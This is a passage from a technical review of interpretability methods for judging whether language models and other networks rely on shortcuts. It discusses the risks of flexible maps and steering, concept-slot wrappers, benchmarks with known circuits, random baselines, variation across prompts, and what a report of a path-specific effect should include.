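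For the gender rule, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 others. In Pythia-1B, the flexible map had a strong effect across layers and a rotation had a weaker one. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 with the flexible map and 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, it multiplied the odds by about 12 with either map, so the problem can also affect ordinary DAS, which uses a rotation.

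The second task, taken from a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests a more plausible hypothesis than gender controlling verb number in English. The hypothesis is that a model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for carrying the one, as in school arithmetic. If so, copying "no carry" from $18 + 11$ into $27 + 64$ should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations could not find such a variable, but the flexible map found one that worked well on held-out problems.

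The researchers moved activations around the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal of the plane, while the answer changed along the other. When they repeated this for real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

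They also trained maps to make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10. This worked for every amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to add 7 to the answer, so the procedure can evidently attach the carry signal to almost any change. This is the most persuasive result because it shows that success at 10 was not evidence for the school method.

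Finally, Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two-dimensional plane from the model's activations. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Ones digits chosen at random produce a carry 45% of the time, so a model that depended on this plane for carrying should have failed many more problems. They acknowledge that other components might have compensated, and that the model may still have a real carry variable, stored non-linearly in a form their map couldn't detect.

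### Inventing a shortcut, or inventing the intended reasoning

A third experiment resembles the film-review example. Llama-3.1-8B classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map on the rule that entertainment is positive and food is negative, regardless of the adjectives. On sentences with new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

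This doesn't confirm a topic shortcut, because reversing the sign of $\lambda$ in the construction would link food to "positive" instead, and the model can't rely on both rules. An ordinary matched pair is a better test. If replacing "concert" with "breakfast" in the text never changes the judgement, topic has no total effect, and there is no shortcut for the map to explain unless the effects of two routes cancel exactly.

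An invented version of the intended reasoning would be harder to detect. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "not", and this works on the usual data. The model may also have a direction that separates conflicting from compatible sentences, perhaps because it was useful in earlier training. A map can join that direction to the one that controls the answer. Copying "conflict" between sentences will then change the answer exactly as the intended reasoning would, and DAS will report a high score.

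The total effect doesn't reveal the error this time, because adding "not" to create a conflict does change the answer. Comparing the learned direction with the whole state may not help either, since patching the whole state can also transfer the influence of "not". If we then used the learned direction as the mediator $M$, the arithmetic of the decomposition would be correct, but we would attribute a large indirect effect to a variable that the network doesn't use.

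Sparse autoencoders might have the same weakness. Sutter, Yao and colleagues speculate that an autoencoder could compress a discriminative direction and a steering direction into a single feature, but they haven't tested this.

### Training a network to keep concepts apart

Researchers can also train a network to have separable concepts instead of searching for them after training. Interchange intervention training uses the same kind of objective as DAS but adjusts the network's weights, so that swapping a designated variable produces the output specified by a hand-written causal model. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) train with interventional mediation analysis instead. Their method needs no hand-written causal model, but it needs training examples labelled for every concept.

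The method freezes a trained network and replaces its final decision stage. A new encoder turns the frozen network's last internal representation into one vector, or slot, per concept. For an aircraft following another, the concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". A vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can record how the concept appears in a given input. A new head computes the output from these slots alone.

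Let $\Delta$ be the change in output when all the slots go from empty to their actual values, and $\Delta_j$ the change when only slot $j$ does. Besides learning the task and the concept labels, the new parts train on four further losses:

- **Necessity:** if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one that represents its presence should not change the output.
- **Sufficiency:** the separate contributions $\Delta_j$ of the concepts that are present, added to the output for empty slots, should give the expert's output.
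- **Independence:** the separate contributions should add up to the total, so training penalises $\lVert \Delta - \sum_j \Delta_j \rVert^2$.
- **Presence:** each concept that is present should contribute at least an equal share.

In the earlier model with output $x + 2m + 3xm$, the total is 6 and the separate contributions are 1 and 2, so the interaction is $6 - 1 - 2 = 3$ and the independence penalty is $3^2 = 9$. Training with this penalty changes the network so that little interaction remains, which avoids the problem of how to divide it. If the task requires an interaction, as in $10sr$, the penalty can reduce accuracy.

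The necessity loss is a strange requirement for a shortcut test because it penalises changes that should happen, such as the label changing when we switch on "the reviewer liked the film" in an unfavourable review. It also conflicts with the other aims, because in an additive model a concept that contributes when present also contributes when we switch it on.

The table shows the percentage of the measured effect that passed through concepts that were present. The earlier designs also predict concepts first and derive the output from them.

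| Task | With the four losses | Same design without them | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5 ± 2.2 | 88.1 ± 4.3 | 50.0 ± 6.2 |
| Car racing | 89.8 ± 2.5 | 87.5 ± 4.9 | 33.1 ± 1.6 |
| Bird species | not tested | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new design, in which an empty slot contributes nothing directly to the output, not from the mediation losses. In car racing, the earlier design reproduced the driving actions much more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0015 compared with 0.0419 for the new design.

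For the aircraft figure, Rountree and colleagues measure a slot's effect by changing a *different* concept. For instance, they compare climbs with dives to see how much the "lead pursuit" slot moves the output. A high score means that slots for present concepts account for most of this movement, not that each slot carries only its own concept. In a film-review version, if changing the actor moved the output through the slot for "the reviewer liked the film", this would count in the model's favour, even though the shortcut would be passing through the wrong slot.

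Two further tests suggest that the separation is fragile. Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept to the aircraft task, which should have carried none of the effect. It carried 98% without the four losses and still carried 28% with them. In a version with a larger encoder, making 10% of the concept labels wrong reduced the share of the effect carried through present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy in predicting concepts hardly changed.

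Even a perfect result would describe the new model, not the original. Rountree and colleagues limit their claims to the effects of concepts on output within the wrapper, their name for the new encoder and head. Training the wrapper on better labels might remove the original film-review classifier's reliance on the actor's name, while biased labels might introduce a reliance the original lacked. The wrapper's direct effect is also zero by design, because everything must pass through the concept slots. A shortcut is still possible, since a slot with 16 numbers has room for the actor's name as well as the opinion.

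The approach makes the most sense for someone who plans to use the wrapper instead of the original. They can then change the name in a review and measure the wrapper's total effect directly.

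## How can a claim of shortcut reliance be validated?

A learned direction or a set of attention heads found by patching can score well without being part of the network's computation. Suppose a researcher claims that 60% of the influence of an actor's name on a film-review classifier passes through three heads. Before relying on that figure, we would want to know whether it holds at ordinary activations and whether the method finds the right components when they are already known. We would also want to know how much the figure varies with the prompts and whether it predicts anything the researcher hasn't already measured.

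### Effects at ordinary activations

Researchers often support a claim about a feature by steering, which means adding a large multiple of the feature's direction to the activations and watching the behaviour change. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show that this can be misleading. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, they studied a sparse autoencoder feature that earlier research had linked to unfamiliar people, films, cities and songs. Steering with this feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

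They then set the feature to chosen values at only the last token of the name. A high but ordinary value raised the rate of declining by only 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). The value that steering produces, about 118, raised it by 12 points, but the feature never went above 32 in ordinary runs. The rest of the steering effect probably comes from editing several tokens instead of one.

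Che and Li propose three ratios that use only values observed on real inputs. Let 1 be an input that shows the behaviour, 0 a matched input that doesn't, and $M$ the feature. With each $Y$ averaged over pairs, the first two ratios are

$$\text{installation} = \frac{Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))}{TE}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))}{TE}.$$

The installation and removal ratios are the pure and total indirect effects as fractions of the total effect, so removal minus installation is the interaction's share. To measure the third ratio, rescue, the researcher weakens the behaviour with an edit earlier in the network, then restores the feature to its original value. The rescue ratio is the fraction of the loss that this reverses. In Llama 3.1 8B, an early edit cut the number of declined questions from 299 to 249 out of 400. Restoring the direction that separates known from unknown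 names brought back 13 of those 50, a rescue ratio of 0.26.

| What was changed | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
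| 147 agreement features, decoder method | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 147 agreement features, encoder method | Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The feature that had a strong steering effect transfers about an eighth of the natural difference between known and unknown names. The interval runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the true share could be zero or as much as a third. In a second test, asking about a video game by its common name instead of a rare abbreviation improved accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole activation from one prompt to the other recovered 10.6 of these points, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none.

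The Llama direction has an interaction of −0.83, close to the $\max(x, m)$ rule, so an installation test alone and a removal test alone would give opposite impressions of its importance.

The last two rows of the table use features that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject-verb agreement. An autoencoder's encoder computes feature values from an activation, and its decoder turns feature values back into an activation. Che and Li's decoder method adds the desired change along each feature's decoder direction, but encoding the edited activation gives values slightly different from the target values. Their encoder method searches for an edit that makes the encoder return the target values almost exactly. This more exact method reproduced the behaviour less well, because later layers use the activation, not the encoder's output. A claim that certain features carry 95% of an effect therefore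 needs to specify how the researcher set the feature values.

Che and Li acknowledge that setting one feature to a natural value can still leave the whole activation in a state that no input produces. A parasite feature could score highly on both installation and removal for this reason. This is a reason to check how far the whole edited activation lies from those in ordinary runs.

### Networks with known answers

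Researchers can plant a cue, as in the actor-name experiment, to check whether a method detects reliance on that cue. Planting a cue doesn't reveal which components carry its influence, so researchers need networks with known circuits to confirm a claim about a path.

Compiled Tracr models have known circuits, but they mostly lack the interactions that complicate patching, and most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (*InterpBench*, 2024) trained 86 small transformers that follow known algorithms but have more realistic weights. They started from interchange intervention training, which leaves components that aren't assigned to any step of the algorithm free to influence the output. Their stricter version also patches these components and penalises any change in the output.

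These networks have two limitations for testing shortcut claims. Training keeps unassigned components from affecting the output, but only on inputs like those in the training set. Inputs on which cue and content conflict may be quite different, so a component outside the "known" circuit could become active on them. Each network also performs a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition.

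Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark with two parts, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find variables. For ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, the first part measures how closely circuits of various sizes reproduce the full model's behaviour. Inspired by InterpBench, they also trained a model with a known circuit for the indirect-object task. For this model, the first part measures how well a method separates that circuit's connections from the others. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing averages 0.5.

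Exact patching of one connection at a time closely reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour on the indirect-object task, with a distance from the full model of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the model with a known circuit, it scored 0.28, below the random scores (0.44), while the best gradient approximation scored 0.81. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for the slow exact method, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of removing many. Whatever the reason, a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour well isn't necessarily the one the model uses. But the 0.28 comes from a single specially trained network, so it is weak evidence against exact patching in general.

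The second part of MIB scores methods such as distributed alignment search by interchange intervention accuracy on most tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on MIB, reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results on this part. Those gains are hard to interpret, since a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any algorithm to a network. This part also excludes every example the model gets wrong, which makes sense for studying how a model succeeds but removes the errors that make a shortcut easiest to recognise.

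Good results on these benchmarks show that a method can recover certain known circuits or variables, but not that it can divide an effect between a shortcut and the intended reasoning, which neither benchmark was built to test. A more relevant test would use the stricter method to train networks to compute rules such as $x + 2m + 3xm$, with each route in designated components. The correct pure effects and interaction would then be known in advance.

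### Comparing with chance

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for studying neural networks need a similar check. Its basic proposal is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If $B$ random copies yield scores $T_1, \ldots, T_B$ and the real network scores $T$, the p-value is

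$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}.$$

If four of 100 random copies score at least as high as the real network, $p$ is $5/101$, or about 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to reach this level if they all score lower than the real network.

The paper tries this on probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, an early language model. But the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes trained on 100 randomised copies of the model. The words of a review already indicate its sentiment, and some of that information survives random processing. An actor's name would survive too, so finding it in a network's activations is no evidence that the network relies on it.

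These experiments don't include patching, and a stronger result than in a fully random network is weak evidence of a shortcut. A better comparison would be with classifiers trained on the same reviews with the actors' names shuffled among them. These classifiers would still recognise names and judge sentiment, but training would not teach them to connect the two. If the search finds an equally strong "name circuit" in them, the original finding is not evidence that the classifier relies on names.

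We can also compare the chosen components with others in the same network. Li and Subramani (2026) did this for six tasks and five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They scored components on 1,000 examples of each task, kept the top 10% for each example, and defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. They compared how much accuracy fell when they removed the circuit with how much it fell when they removed a random set of the same size, with the same mix of attention heads and MLP layers.

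For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the random set. But with one scoring method, removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage on average, within 0.7 percentage points. Many of the components seem to be ones that any task needs. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific to their task, with a gap of 29.4 points, but much less consistent across examples. Recurring neurons made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit, while recurring whole components made up 89%.

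The scoring method also strongly affected which components a circuit included. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits found by two methods on the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by one of those methods on two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Comparing the effect of removing the proposed shortcut components with that of removing a random set of heads is not enough to validate a shortcut claim. If removing the proposed components reduces the effect of the actor's name, a researcher should also check how much it reduces the effect of the reviewer's opinion and the model's performance on unrelated tasks. Similar reductions in all three suggest that the removal damaged the model generally.

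### How much the answer varies with the prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that rewording a task can change the circuit almost completely. It traced a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences that tested subject-verb agreement. The sentences came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. A circuit averaged over all the templates may therefore not describe how the model handles any of them.

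Other studies also find that wording matters, but to different degrees. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one version of a task worked on another version in fewer than half of the pairs tested. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for indirect objects in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese group first by sentence template and then by language.

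However, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that, on average, 73% of certain task-related attention heads were the same whether the prompt gave examples or instructions. These results are compatible because Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared the connections between heads, and the same heads can be connected in different ways. A claim about a path concerns connections, so rewording the prompt is more likely to invalidate it than to invalidate a claim about which heads matter.

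Some variation in shortcut shares comes from dividing the path effect by a small total effect. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found the same problem with circuit scores, which are divided by the full model's effect. Extreme scores tended to occur on examples where that effect was small. Suppose one review has a path effect of 0.9 and a total effect of 1.0, and another has a path effect of 0.3 but a total effect of only 0.1 because other paths push the opposite way. The shares are 90% and 300%, which average 195%. Dividing the average path effect by the average total effect gives 109%. The second calculation is more stable, but a share above 100% still indicates that paths are cancelling, so the researcher should also report the effects themselves.

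Confidence intervals should reflect the kind of variation across which the claim is supposed to hold. Che and Li tested their agreement features on 232 sentence pairs built from 58 groups of nouns. Because pairs that share a noun aren't independent, they resampled whole groups and recalculated the numerator and denominator each time. Likewise, 200 reviews that all contain the same actor's name provide a lot of evidence about that name but little about actors in general. Calculating an interval for the broader claim would require resampling actors.

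### Predicting what happens when cue and content conflict

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three levels from Pearl's work. For the film-review classifier, an associational claim is that a head's activation indicates whether the actor's name is present. An interventional claim is that overwriting the activation changes the label on average over the tested reviews. A counterfactual claim is that, for one review, the label would have been different if the head had not received the name. They argue that evidence for a claim at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next, and that even a correct counterfactual claim about one input doesn't extend to others without a model of how the inputs are related.

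They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about patching itself, because anyone can rerun the same review with a specified activation and see the result. The warning applies better to claims about concepts. In their example, sentiment and topic might always change together in the available data. Patching the combination would then measure a real effect, but it would be wrong to attribute that effect to "sentiment" alone.

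A good way to test both the shortcut label and the estimated effect is to predict the response to new inputs on which cue and content disagree. In the earlier model, with log-odds of $x + 2m + 3xm$, adding "not" has a total effect of 6 on ordinary data and a pure direct effect of 1. A researcher can therefore predict that adding "not" without creating a conflict will raise the log-odds by 1, then write such sentences and check. If the log-odds rise by 4 instead, the supposed intended route was carrying part of the shortcut. A prediction based only on the total effect would be 6, so the test can also show whether the path analysis improved the prediction.

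The forecast needs to be about effects, because two classifiers with the same share can make different errors. Suppose two film-review classifiers have log-odds for "positive" of $-2 + s + 4r$ and $-0.5 + s + 4r$, where $s$ is 1 if the review contains the actor's name, $r$ is 1 if its opinion is favourable, and each is otherwise 0. The name's share is 20% in both. Given an unfavourable review that contains the name, the first classifier assigns "positive" a probability of 27% and the second 62%, so only the second gets the label wrong.

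The test inputs must also be new. Che and Li found that, in the published data for the agreement features, the training and test sets used the same twenty groups of nouns and 113 of the 120 test rows repeated training content. They wrote sentences with new nouns and settled the features and methods before running the final test.

A successful forecast doesn't prove that the influence travels along the proposed path, since a different set of components could produce the same response. The forecast is more informative when combined with installation and removal, which test the components directly. If conflicting inputs cannot be constructed, as when toxicity and its superficial correlates always occur together, the claim about what each path carries remains an assumption.

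### What to report

Lin and Liu argue for stating such assumptions openly in their 2026 position paper, *Mechanistic interpretability must disclose identification assumptions for causal claims*. For a shortcut claim, the main ones are usually that the edit changed only the cue, that each mediator carries what its label suggests, and that the results extend to other prompts. Besides these assumptions, a report of a path-specific effect should give:

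- **Input pair:** the exact difference between the two inputs, how the researcher chose the pairs, and which pairs they discarded.
- **Mediators:** the components, token positions and paths, how the researcher selected them, and how they wrote in new values.
- **Baseline:** which input supplied everything that the researcher didn't patch, and the scale of the output.
- **Both patching directions:** the pure and the total effect, with the total effect of the whole input change alongside.
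- **Interaction:** its size and sign, as a separate number.
- **Range over orders:** the smallest and largest share the shortcut can receive, such as 1/6 to 4/6 for $x + 2m + 3xm$.
- **Uncertainty:** intervals that resample cues and templates as well as individual prompts, and results for random components and comparison networks.
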